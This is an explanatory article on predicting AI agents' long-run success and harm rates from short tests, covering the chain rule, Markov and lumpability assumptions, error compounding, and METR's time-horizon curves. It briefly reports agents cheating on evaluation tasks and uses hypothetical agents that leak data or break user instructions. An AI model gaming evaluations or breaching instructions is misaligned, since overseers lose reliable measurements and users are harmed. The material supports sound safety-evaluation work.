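# Predicting the behaviour of AI agents over long runs from short evaluations

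## What it means to predict a long run from short tests

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to run commands, open web pages, edit files and send messages, and that keeps working until a task ends. Developers and outside evaluators test most agents on short tasks, some of which consist of a single action. Users then give the same agents work that lasts for hours or days. Predicting a long run from short evaluations means calculating, from results on short tasks, how often an agent will complete a long one and how often it will do damage along the way.

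Calculating a long-run prediction from short tests takes little more than multiplication. The prediction is uncertain because the agent's earlier actions can affect its later ones. Text from those actions stays in the model's context, files the agent has changed stay changed, and a mistake in the first hour can affect the fifth. A short test that starts clean doesn't include these effects.

### Agents, steps and runs

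Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. A step is one pass through that loop, in which the model reads its context, acts and receives a result. If a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, the agent might search for the error message in one step, open a file in the next, and make an edit or run a test in a later one. A run, also called a trajectory or a rollout, is the whole sequence of steps from the start of the task to its end. In an end-to-end run, the agent works from start to finish on the history and state that it has itself produced.

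The context is all the text the model reads at a given step. It holds the instructions, the tool descriptions and, usually, a record of earlier actions and their results, so it grows during the run. Every model has a limit on how much it can read at once. Near that limit, the software can use compaction, which replaces the long context with a summary. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs in the summary, drops redundant tool outputs, and continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Agents can also have stored memory, which consists of notes they write outside the context and read back later. In an example from Anthropic, a Claude agent playing Pokémon keeps tallies over thousands of game steps and uses its notes to resume play after its context is cleared.

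*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, treats long tasks, long contexts and long memory as independent properties, though they are easy to confuse. An agent with a short context can work through a long task if the surrounding software, called the harness, keeps summarising the context, and a system with a very long context may still start each session without any information from the last. The harness also runs the agent's loop, executes the tools and handles memory and retries. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of "an agent" is always a test of the model and harness together. A forecast therefore applies only to that combination, and a change in how the harness summarises the context can invalidate it even if the model stays the same.

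### Why evaluators test short pieces

The obvious way to learn how an agent behaves over a long run is to have it complete many long runs and count the results, but time is one obstacle. METR, a nonprofit that measures the capabilities of AI systems, does six runs for each task, about 1,000 in all, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. These should take about a day, but broken infrastructure, faulty tasks and the human review of suspected cheating usually stretch the work to at least one or two weeks.

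Long tasks are also scarce. In January 2026 the suite held 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a skilled person eight hours or more. METR (2026) had measured human working times for only 5 of those 31, and the other times were estimates. By May METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the capabilities it covers as getting harder to measure, although it adds tasks far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

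Short tests are also likely to miss rare events. If an agent does something dangerous once in 10,000 steps, a test of 300 steps has about a 3% chance of including it. An evaluator can get around this by starting the agent at the moment of interest, say with a confidential file open and an outgoing message half written, and repeating the test a thousand times. A test that starts from a prepared intermediate state of a longer task is a checkpoint trial. The evaluator must then work out what the results from that one moment imply about a run that passes through many different moments.

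### The chain rule

Suppose a task divides into stages, each with its own check, and the run succeeds only if every stage does. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, use the example of a software job: find the bug, change the data model, update the interface, pass the final tests. A stage may take one step or two hundred. Write S₁ for success at stage 1, S₂ for success at stage 2, and so on. The chain rule of probability then gives

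P(all n stages succeed) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁, S₂) × … × P(Sₙ | S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given that". Each factor is the chance of passing a stage among the runs that have passed all the earlier ones.

This equation is always exact, whatever the agent remembers or forgets, as an example with counts shows. Suppose 100 runs begin, 90 pass the first stage, and 72 of those 90 pass the second. The product is 90/100 × 72/90. The 90s cancel, leaving 72/100, the share of runs that passed both stages.

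The exactness has a price. The factors describe stages as they occur inside end-to-end runs, and an evaluator who already had enough of those would need no forecast. A checkpoint trial estimates a different number, the success rate at a stage when the agent starts from a state that someone has prepared for it. Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference with four separate repairs to a program. If an agent manages each one 80% of the time when tested separately, the product is 0.8⁴, or 41%. Now let the agent complete all four in only 10% of full runs. The chain rule still holds, but at least one of its factors must have been lower in the full run than the 80% from the separate tests. Earlier edits may have damaged the code, or a long record of tool outputs may have distracted the model. (The horizon residual, which a later section takes up, puts a number on this gap.)

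### Three assumptions behind a forecast

Replacing the factors in the chain rule with results from short tests requires an assumption about how the past affects the next step. Three different assumptions allow this, and discussions of agent reliability often fail to distinguish them.

The Markov assumption is that, given the present state, earlier history does not change the probabilities of what comes next. If it holds, an evaluator can start a test in the middle of a task without replaying the 500 steps that would have led there. Whether it holds depends on what counts as the state. Suppose compaction at step 60 deletes an instruction that the user gave at step 3. If the state is just "editing code", it is the same before and after the deletion, even though the agent's chance of breaking the instruction has changed. A state that included the whole context would be different after the deletion.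 The next section covers the choice between full and coarse states.

Time-homogeneity means that these probabilities are the same early and late in a run. If it holds, a rate measured over the first 50 steps also applies at step 5,000. It can fail even for an agent with no memory, because the hard part of a job often comes at the end.

Independence is a stronger assumption than the Markov assumption. It means that the outcome of one step carries no information about the outcome of any other. Some long jobs come close to this, such as solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems, but METR does not count that as a 1,000-hour task because it is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Independence is hard to believe for METR's typical long task, debugging a complex system, because each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

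Independent steps always satisfy the Markov assumption, but steps that satisfy it need not be independent. For example, an agent might get a step wrong 1% of the time after a right step and 50% of the time after a wrong one, with nothing else affecting the outcome. This process is Markov because the next step depends on the past only through the latest step, and it is time-homogeneous because the two percentages never change. Yet its steps are strongly dependent, because an error is fifty times as likely after a wrong step as after a right one.

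The dependence changes the forecast. Over a long record, about 2% of this agent's steps are wrong (0.01 / 0.51, or 1.96%). An evaluator who used that average and assumed the steps were independent would put the chance of 100 right steps in a row at 0.9804¹⁰⁰, about 14%. If the agent's previous step was right, the true chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%. It is higher because the errors cluster, leaving long stretches without any. The chain rule gives the correct answer because each of its factors is the success rate after only right steps, 99%, while the evaluator's average also includes steps that follow errors.

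Averages over different tasks can mislead in the same way. METR reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were an independent fair coin toss, only one task in 64 would show six successes in six attempts. Peng and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to multiply stage rates within each task before averaging over tasks. An agent that always passes both stages of one task and never passes either stage of another averages 50% at each stage. Multiplying those averages gives 25%, but the agent completes half the tasks.

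These distinctions also help explain why success usually falls as tasks get longer. Peng and colleagues separate three causes. First, more stages give ordinary errors more chances to occur, even if no stage is harder than before. Second, long tasks may contain harder stages, which violates time-homogeneity. Third, the agent's own earlier work may make later stages harder. This history dependence violates the Markov assumption wherever the description of the state leaves out the relevant history. A company deciding whether to deploy an agent on one kind of task may only need to know that the success rate is low, but predicting the agent's results on a different long task requires knowing the cause.

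### Two sums

The simplest forecast assumes that every step succeeds with the same probability p, that the steps are independent and that no error can be repaired. The chance of getting through n steps is then pⁿ. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of getting through 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance drops below one half at step 69.

Small errors in p cause large errors in the prediction for a long run. With a rate of 99.9%, the same run succeeds 90% of the time, and with 98% it succeeds 13% of the time. A short test that cannot distinguish 98% from 99.9% therefore provides almost no information about the long run, even if all the assumptions hold.

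The other calculation concerns harm. If an agent has a 0.01% chance of taking an unsafe action at each step and works for 10,000 steps, the chance that it never takes one is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that it takes at least one is about 63%. In both calculations, the number of steps times the chance of a bad event at each step is exactly one, so the average number of bad events is one and the chance of none is close to 1/e, or 37%.

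Both results depend on a constant hazard rate, which is the chance of failing next given no failure so far. Chen and colleagues call independent compounding a useful null model, "not an empirically confirmed law". Real runs depart from it, and a later section on fitted curves covers hazard rates that rise or fall.

### Whether everything goes right, and whether anything goes wrong

The success question about a long run is whether everything needed for the task went right, and the harm question is whether anything harmful happened even once. An agent can do well on one and badly on the other, for instance by finishing a data migration perfectly but posting a password in a public log along the way. Evaluators have begun to test for success and harm separately. Chen and colleagues cite OS-Harm, a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, whose creators thought earlier work had largely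 overlooked harm while pursuing capability. A progress report by METR (2026) describes plans for "propensity evaluations", which concern whether AI systems may take catastrophic actions in practice, rather than whether they can.

The two questions resemble two measures that Anthropic recommends for repeated attempts at one task. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row, and a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. More attempts make at least one success more likely, which is good when the event is a solution. The harm question is also about the chance of at least one event, but the event is unwelcome, so a longer run raises the risk.

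The questions differ most clearly when an agent can recover from errors. The formula pⁿ treats every error as final, but an agent that makes a faulty edit can see a test fail, undo the edit and lose only a few steps. The formula can therefore greatly underestimate the chance of success, and allowing more steps can raise that chance. On *Odysseys*, a benchmark of long web tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of tasks perfectly with a limit of 100 steps and 76.5% with a limit of 200 (*Odysseys*, 2026).

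Those additional steps also give the agent more chances to cause harm. At a 0.01% chance per step, a run that uses all 200 steps has about a 2% chance of an unsafe action, against 1% for a run of 100. Recovery reduces harm when the damage takes several steps to complete, as when an agent prepares a payment to the wrong account and cancels it before confirming, or when someone can restore what was lost. It does not help when the first unsafe action is itself the harm, such as sending an email that discloses someone's medical records.

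The answers can differ widely, as they do for the agent with right and wrong steps. After 100 steps, there is a 98% chance that its latest step was right and a 63% chance that it has taken at least one wrong step. The 98% figure is the relevant one if a wrong step is a coding fault that the agent repairs before it returns to right steps, but the 63% figure is relevant if a wrong step discloses a password.

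## Theory: when an agent with memory satisfies the Markov assumption

Whether an agent satisfies the Markov assumption depends on what counts as the state. An agent with a long memory satisfies it if the state includes that memory, but even an agent with almost no memory can violate it if the state omits something as simple as a changed file. The assumption is true if the state is described completely, but such a description is far too detailed to measure. With a description short enough to measure easily, the assumption is usually at least slightly false.

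### The full state

The full state is everything that can affect the next step: the context, any stored memory, the environment (files, databases, open web pages) and the agent's settings. Suppose the model's weights stay fixed during the run. The model then has a fixed probability of producing each possible action in a given context. The result of the action depends on the environment, and the harness follows fixed rules when it adds that result to the context. Something that happened at step 3 can affect step 60 only if it left a trace that is still part of the state. So the process is Markov over its full state. It is also time-homogeneous, because the rules stay the same throughout.

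*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a language model on its own. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If its vocabulary has T tokens and its context window holds K of them, every text of up to K tokens is a state, and there are T + T² + … + Tᴷ states. From any state the model can move to only T states, one for each token it might add. Once the window is full, the oldest token drops out to make room. In the paper's smallest example, with two tokens and a window of three, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. The researchers trained a small model on a sequence of 0s and 1s, prompted it with all 14 texts and recorded the probabilities in a 14 × 14 table, which completely describes the model's behaviour.

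The same table for GPT-3, a model from 2020, would have about 10⁹⁶³² non-zero entries, but GPT-3's training text had only about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens. An agent built on such a model has even more possible states, because its state also includes files and stored notes.

An evaluator needs only the part of the table that covers states the agent visits, but can't estimate even this part by counting, because that requires many visits to the same state and each state is visited only once. The context grows during a run, so the full state at step 50 differs from every earlier one, and two runs of the same task soon differ in their wording. Zekri and colleagues class all texts shorter than the window as transient, meaning that the chain leaves them and never comes back.

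A checkpoint trial partly avoids this problem. Restarting the agent a thousand times from one saved full state measures the transition probabilities out of that state. But those runs may reach as many as a thousand different states, and the trial does not measure what happens from any of them.

Zekri and colleagues also prove that the chain eventually settles into an equilibrium in which each state has a fixed long-run frequency. This equilibrium is of little use for predicting long runs because it is the same whatever text the model started from, so the state of an agent that reached it would carry no information about its task. Reaching it would also take a very long time. Their bound on the distance from equilibrium is multiplied by 1 − 2ε with each full window of text, where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K tokens. If ε is one in a million,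 a value they use for illustration, the bound falls below 1% only after about 2.3 million windows.

### What breaks the Markov property of the full state

The argument for the full state assumes that nothing outside that state affects the run, but other agents often do. If two agents edit the same code, the result of one agent's next test depends on what the other is about to write, and therefore on the other's context and notes. Treating the two agents as one system with a joint state restores the Markov property, but the evaluator must then save and restart both together.

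People and websites also change the agent's environment during a run. The Markov assumption still holds if these changes occur at random with fixed probabilities, but it fails if they depend on earlier events that the state does not include. For example, a colleague who has received three wrong reports from an agent may stop answering its questions, and no file or context records the colleague's patience.

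Model updates violate time-homogeneity. A developer may replace the weights or the harness partway through a months-long deployment, after which the same context leads to different probabilities. Adding the version number to the state corrects the description, but the evaluator still has no measurements of the new version.

### Coarse states and lumpability

Full states are too detailed to measure, so evaluators group them under labels called coarse states, such as "editing code" or "has read private data". An agent might enter "editing code" hundreds of times in a day's work, so the transition rates for that state are easy to count. However, a process can be Markov over its full states but not over its coarse states.

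John Kemeny and J. Laurie Snell, two American mathematicians, published the condition under which the labels stay Markov, which they called lumpability. Sort the full states into groups. The chain is lumpable if, for every two groups A and B and every two full states s and s′ in A,

P(next state is in B | s) = P(next state is in B | s′)

The groups form a Markov chain, whatever state the run starts in, if any two full states in the same group have the same probability of moving to any given other group. Two contexts can differ in every sentence and still belong to the same group, as long as the differences don't affect which group comes next.

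Take the earlier example of compaction deleting a user's instruction, and suppose that the instruction is never to edit a certain file. The label "editing code" then covers two kinds of full state, with these made-up probabilities for the next step:

| Full state within "editing code" | Keeps editing | Runs tests | Breaks the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction still in context | 69.9% | 30% | 0.1% |
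| Instruction deleted | 68% | 30% | 2% |

The rows differ, so the chain is not lumpable under these labels. But if the evaluator only wants to know how often the agent tests its work, and counts a breach of the instruction as ordinary editing, both rows become 70% and 30%. The condition then holds, as long as the agent carries on in the same way after a breach. Labels can therefore be detailed enough to predict success but too coarse to predict harm.

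When the condition fails, the evaluator can still count how often "editing code" leads to a breach, but the result is an average over the full states in the sample. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, use such averages to summarise an agent that has learned by trial and error. Their method groups states in which the agent takes the same action, then splits the groups until no remaining feature has much influence on the reward the agent expects. They point out that the resulting probabilities are right for a randomly chosen member of a group but not for any particular member. To predict several steps ahead, they add a "simplifying Markov assumption". This introduces some error, but they report that it works well on their test problems.

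An average of this kind stays accurate only if the mixture of full states stays the same, and a language agent's mixture is likely to shift during a run. At step 10, most of the full states under "editing code" have short contexts and intact instructions, but by step 1,000 many have long contexts or instructions that are no longer intact.

### Short contexts, long contexts, memory files and compaction

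Suppose an agent sorts customer messages into queues, and its harness clears the context after each message. Before each message arrives, the label "ready" covers full states that differ only in what the queues contain. If the queues don't affect the sorting and the messages come at random from the same stream, each of these states has the same chance of leading to a mistake, so the condition holds. Clearing the context is not enough if the agent can also edit the file that holds the sorting rules, because one bad edit on Monday affects every message for the rest of the week.

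If the harness keeps the whole record in the context, "ready" covers both an agent that has sorted nothing and one that has sorted 400 messages and made a dozen mistakes. The condition then holds only if the record doesn't affect how the agent handles the next message. Experiments can test this, and a later section describes measurements of self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors raise its error rate. If the record does matter, the evaluator can split "ready" into separate states by the length of the context and the number of earlier mistakes.

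*Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model* (Huang, 2026) explains when memory has to be part of the state in models that predict a compressed description of the future. If two histories lead to the same visible state but leave different memories, the next state can have different probabilities, so the Markov assumption holds for the visible state and memory together but not for the visible state alone. An agent's coarse state therefore has to include whatever in its memory files affects its behaviour, such as whether they give a correct or an outdated path to the database.

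Compaction can bring the labels closer to the condition, because two runs with different histories may end up with summaries containing the same facts and behave alike from then on. It can also move the labels further from the condition by losing a fact that matters. Suppose each compaction has a 10% chance of deleting the instruction about the file, and nothing restores it. After one compaction, the instruction is missing in 10% of runs, and "editing code" leads to a breach 0.29% of the time on average. After five compactions, it is missing in 41% of runs and the average is 0.88%, even though the two rates in the table haven't changed. A test that stops after the first compaction would therefore understate the later rate by a factor of three.

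### Higher-order chains

An evaluator who suspects that history matters can let the next label depend on the last k labels instead of only the latest one, which gives a Markov chain of order k. The toy model of Zekri and colleagues learned a chain of order three, in which each digit depends on the sum of the previous three. The single digits do not form a first-order chain, but strings of three digits do, because each string contains all the history that affects the next digit. Similarly, any chain of order k becomes a first-order chain when its states are strings of k labels.

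Higher-order chains need more data. With ten labels, a first-order chain has 90 free probabilities to estimate, nine for each current label, because the ten probabilities for the next label must sum to one. A second-order chain has 900 and a fifth-order chain has 900,000. Many of the five-label sequences that a fifth-order chain depends on would never occur in the records of a few hundred runs.

A higher order also helps only with recent history. If compaction deletes an instruction at step 60, this still affects the agent at step 200, and no chain of a practical order covers the 140 steps between them. Adding a yes-or-no label for whether the instruction is still in the context would solve this, but the evaluator has to know to track that instruction. The added label doubles the ten labels to 20, which leaves 380 probabilities to estimate. Statistical tests such as the comparison of first-order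 and second-order chains in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) can detect that recent labels matter, but they can easily miss the effect of a much earlier event.

### The Chapman–Kolmogorov check

The Markov assumption has a consequence that an evaluator can test without knowing what the labels leave out. To get from state i to state k in m + n steps, the agent must be in some state j after m steps. If the assumption and time-homogeneity both hold, then

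P(i to k in m + n steps) = Σⱼ P(i to j in m steps) × P(j to k in n steps)

where the sum runs over all possible intermediate states. This is the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation. Asadi, Misra and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Simple Approach to Multi-step Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, derive the version for n single steps. They start from the chain rule, in which each factor depends on all earlier states, and the Markov assumption enters at just one line, where they drop everything but the latest state.

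To carry out the check, the evaluator puts the one-step rates in a matrix, raises it to the nth power, and compares the result with how often complete runs get from i to k in n steps. For the agent in the previous section that errs 1% of the time after a right step and 50% of the time after a wrong one, the chance of a wrong step two steps after a right one should be 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.5, or 1.49%. If the observed rate is 3%, either the labels omit something relevant or the rates change during the run, but the check does not show which. Huang describes a related test, which estimates a separate matrix for each number of steps and measures how far the matrices for longer intervals are from the products of those for shorter ones.

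A process can pass the check without being Markov. Suppose an agent's outcomes come in threes, where the first two are fair coin tosses and the third is a success exactly when the first two differ. Any two outcomes are independent, so every transition rate, over any number of steps, is one half, and the equation holds. Yet the first two outcomes in each group together determine the third. A real agent is unlikely to follow such a neat pattern, but the example shows that the check can miss dependence on combinations of earlier outcomes.

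### Two forecasts from ten-step tests

To see how much this can affect a forecast, suppose an evaluator runs many ten-step tests and has only one label, "working", for an agent that has not yet failed.

In the first example, the agent starts clean. At each step it has a 0.5% chance of failing and a 1% chance of becoming contaminated, perhaps by writing a false belief into its notes. A contaminated agent fails with a 5% chance at each step and never recovers. The chance that it is still working after n steps is

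0.985ⁿ + (0.01 / 0.035) × (0.985ⁿ − 0.95ⁿ)

The first term covers runs that are still clean, and the second covers runs that have been contaminated but haven't failed yet. Together they give a 93.4% probability of no failure in ten steps. An evaluator who treats a 200-step run as 20 ten-step tests in a row calculates a probability of 0.934²⁰, or about 26%, but the true figure is 6.3%. If failing means leaking a customer's data, the evaluator expects a leak in 74% of runs, while leaks actually occur in 94%.

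The forecast is too optimistic because each ten-step test starts clean, whereas the later parts of a long run often start contaminated. Among runs still working, the chance of failure per step rises from 0.5% at the first step towards 1.5%, but the short test implies a constant rate of about 0.7%. The process is Markov if the evaluator treats clean and contaminated as separate states. With those two states, the rates above give exactly 6.3%. If the records don't show contamination, this is a hidden Markov model, and the evaluator has to infer the state from its effects.

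A higher-order chain would hardly help here, since every run that hasn't failed has the same history of "working" labels. The Chapman–Kolmogorov check works, but it needs a lot of data at short lengths. Squaring the ten-step success rate predicts 87.3% success at 20 steps, while the true rate is 84.8%, and the evaluator would need about 2,200 runs of each length for this gap to reach twice its standard error. At 100 steps, the ten-step rate predicts 51% success and the true rate is 28%, so about 160 runs of each length are enough. A modest number of much longer runs is therefore much better for detecting this problem than a large number of slightly longer ones.

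The second example has no contamination, but the tasks differ in difficulty. Half have a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a step, and the other half have a constant rate of 5%. In ten-step tests the agent succeeds on 99.0% of the easy tasks and 59.9% of the hard ones, an average of 79.4%. Extrapolating this to 100 steps gives 0.794¹⁰, or 10%. The agent actually completes 90.5% of the easy tasks and 0.6% of the hard ones, an average of 46%.

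This time the forecast is too pessimistic. Runs on hard tasks fail early and leave the sample, so the runs left at step 100 are nearly all on easy tasks, and the average hazard rate has dropped from 2.55% to about 0.13% even though no individual run has become safer. Peng and colleagues' advice to multiply within each task before averaging solves the problem completely, since the average of 0.990¹⁰ and 0.599¹⁰ is the right answer. Whenever each task has its own constant hazard rate, multiplying the averages can never give too high a forecast, because the average of several numbers' tenth powers is always at least the tenth power of their average. Fitted curves for benchmark results often show a declining hazard rate, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks is one possible reason.

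Ignoring the hidden part of the state can therefore make a forecast too high or too low, and a single ten-step success rate doesn't show which. The 93.4% in the first example is compatible with 6.3% success at 200 steps, with 26% if the hazard rate is constant, and with 93.4% if the agent fails within ten steps on 6.6% of tasks and never fails on the others. Without further assumptions, the ten-step test shows only that success at 200 steps can't be higher than success at ten. Real agents may face a mixture of tasks and also become contaminated. The two errors can then partly cancel, so a correct forecast at one length might be luck.

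### How small errors grow

Both examples use exact rates, but real estimates are slightly off. Suppose the labels are Markov and, from each label, the estimated probability of moving to any given set of labels is wrong by at most ε. Then the forecast probability of any set of labels after n steps is wrong by at most nε. An error of 0.1 percentage points at each step could put a 200-step forecast off by up to 20 points.

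Errors can grow much faster when a model predicts an exact future state and then uses its own prediction as the starting point for the next one. Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Myopic World Models*, study this for world models, which predict how an environment responds to actions. Suppose the environment is deterministic and each one-step prediction is wrong by at most ε. Suppose also that two states a small distance apart are at most L times that distance apart after one step. L is called the Lipschitz constant. At each step, the old error grows by a factor of at most L and the new prediction adds up to ε, so after K steps the total error is at most

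ε × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᴷ⁻¹)

The bound depends almost entirely on whether L is above 1. With ε = 0.01 and K = 100, the bound is 0.1 if L is 0.9, 1 if L is 1, and 26 if L is 1.05.

In experiments, errors often grow this way, but not always. Asadi and colleagues found that a one-step model of the video game Breakout predicted the screen well for three steps and then quickly became inaccurate. Li and colleagues tested models on a simulated cheetah running under a trained controller. The squared error of MoSim, a step-by-step simulator, rose from 0.28 after one step to 11.0 after 100, while the error of their own model, which predicts the final state directly, rose from 0.19 to 0.45. But when the cheetah moved at random, MoSim's error after 200 steps was 0.32, lower than the direct model's 0.51.

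The bound is hard to apply to language agents because it needs a measure of distance between states. Positions and speeds have such a measure, but any distance based on wording would make L enormous, because two instructions that differ only by the word "not" can lead to opposite actions.

In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the learner's mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose the learner departs from the expert's action with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and the loss at each step is between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the learner's expected total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The bound grows with T² because one mistake can take the learner into states where nobody has measured its error rate, and in the worst case it then gets every remaining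 step wrong. With a 0.1% error rate and 100 steps, the bound is 10 mistakes, whereas independent errors would give an average of 0.1.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a 2006 example in which mistakes do grow quadratically with the number of steps. The example's formula matches a process in which one error makes all later answers wrong until another error makes them right again. At the same error rate, that process makes about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps.

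They also give a much tighter bound for cases where mistakes are recoverable. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is at most uTε. If the expert can get back on track within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to T. With u = 3, the 100-step task has an expected extra cost of at most 0.3.

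The two bounds also define ε differently. In the quadratic bound, it is the error rate in the expert's states, while in the linear bound it is the error rate in the states the learner itself reaches. Neither theorem depends on how the learner was trained, so both apply to an agent tested against reference solutions, as long as "state" means the full state. Checkpoint trials that start from a tidy state prepared by an engineer measure the error rate in the quadratic bound, so quadratic growth is still possible. Trials that start from states saved during the agent's own runs measure the error rate in the linear bound.

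Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the quadratic bound makes ordinary imitation look worse than it is. They analyse learners trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a learner for giving low probability to the expert's action, and bound the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state and the learner uses one set of parameters for all steps, the reward it loses relative to the expert grows only linearly with the length of the task. If the total reward for a run is also capped, that loss does not depend on the task's length. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, imitators did no worse on longer tasks. Quadratic growth remains possible when the learner has a separate policy for each step, or when the expert acts at random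 and mistakes are hard to undo.

These results concern how many demonstrations a learner needs during training. The original worst case still applies when an evaluator knows only a finished agent's error rate in prepared states, because that rate does not measure what the agent does after its first mistake.

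## Success rates fitted against task length

A success rate measured at one task length is weak evidence about much longer tasks, as the ten-step examples showed. An evaluator with results at many lengths can fit a curve to them and read off a success rate for any length. METR's time horizon is the best-known product of this method. The usual curves agree in the middle of the data, but their estimates differ greatly for very reliable performance and for very long tasks.

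### How METR fits the curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds, while speeding up a program that tests trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes about eight hours. For most tasks, skilled professionals made timed attempts, and the geometric mean of the successful times became the task's length. Each agent tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a pass or a fail.

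The researchers fitted a curve to each agent's results, which gives the chance of success on a task of length t as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

The chance of success is one half at t = h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other parameter, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives an average slope for this suite equivalent to β = 0.87 in the formula above. Each doubling of length then multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

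The same two numbers give the horizon for any other success rate. For 80%, it is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a fifth of h at the average slope. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

Length here means the time a person takes to do the task. METR warns that a two-hour horizon does not mean an agent can act alone for two hours, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete. To convert a horizon into a number of steps, an evaluator would have to count the steps the agent takes on tasks of that length.

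### Current values and the 16-hour limit

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 reached about 110 minutes in 2025. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a March review of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gave 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) estimated a horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol of 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating.

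The limit exists because the suite behind these figures has no task longer than 30 hours. Little data constrains the curve at the longest task lengths, so a few tasks can change the estimate substantially. When METR excluded the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

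Results on the easiest tasks also affect the curve's predictions for long tasks. The fitted curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them, and even a few such failures make the whole curve shallower. METR tested this by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. This strictly improved Opus 4.6's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

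*How to game the METR plot*, an essay critical of the method, gives an earlier example. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours but never on tasks of two to four hours. A smooth curve can't match such a sudden drop, and the fitted horizon was 59 minutes, even though the model succeeded more often than not on tasks of one to two hours.

### Ord's half-life

METR's curve describes how success falls with length without explaining why. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve with a mechanism behind it. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time that a task contains. Success then decays like a radioactive element:

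p(t) = 0.5ˣ, where x = t/h

In Ord's model, the 50% time horizon is a half-life, so doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task has a 25% chance of completing two in a row. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do an eight-hour task can't simply do a 16-hour task by splitting it in two.

The proposed mechanism is a chain of subtasks of equal length, to which the formula pⁿ from the first section applies. The evaluator doesn't have to know where the subtasks begin and end, because an hour's work has the same chance of success whether it is divided into six ten-minute pieces or into one 20-minute piece and forty one-minute pieces. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that agents do fail this way, and hence that they are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

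The model has only one parameter, so its predictions are easy to check. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the predicted 80% horizon was 19 minutes and the measured one was 15, which Ord considered within the margin of error. However, Kwa and colleagues found that models' 50% horizons were four to six times their 80% horizons, rather than the predicted three. Part of the excess came from METR's fitting procedure, which penalised steep slopes until March 2026 and so generally lowered models' 80% horizons.

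People departed from the model more clearly. They succeeded on about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would imply 6% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded on more than 20% of tasks of that length. Ord suggested that people might be better at repairing failed subtasks. He also pointed out that the human data combined people of different ability, which can have the same effect as a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

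### A hazard rate that falls with length

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which engineers and medical statisticians use when the risk of failure changes with age. It adds one parameter, k, to Ord's model:

p(t) = 0.5ˣ, where x = (t/h)ᵏ

With k = 1, this is the constant-hazard curve. The hazard rate falls with length if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model.

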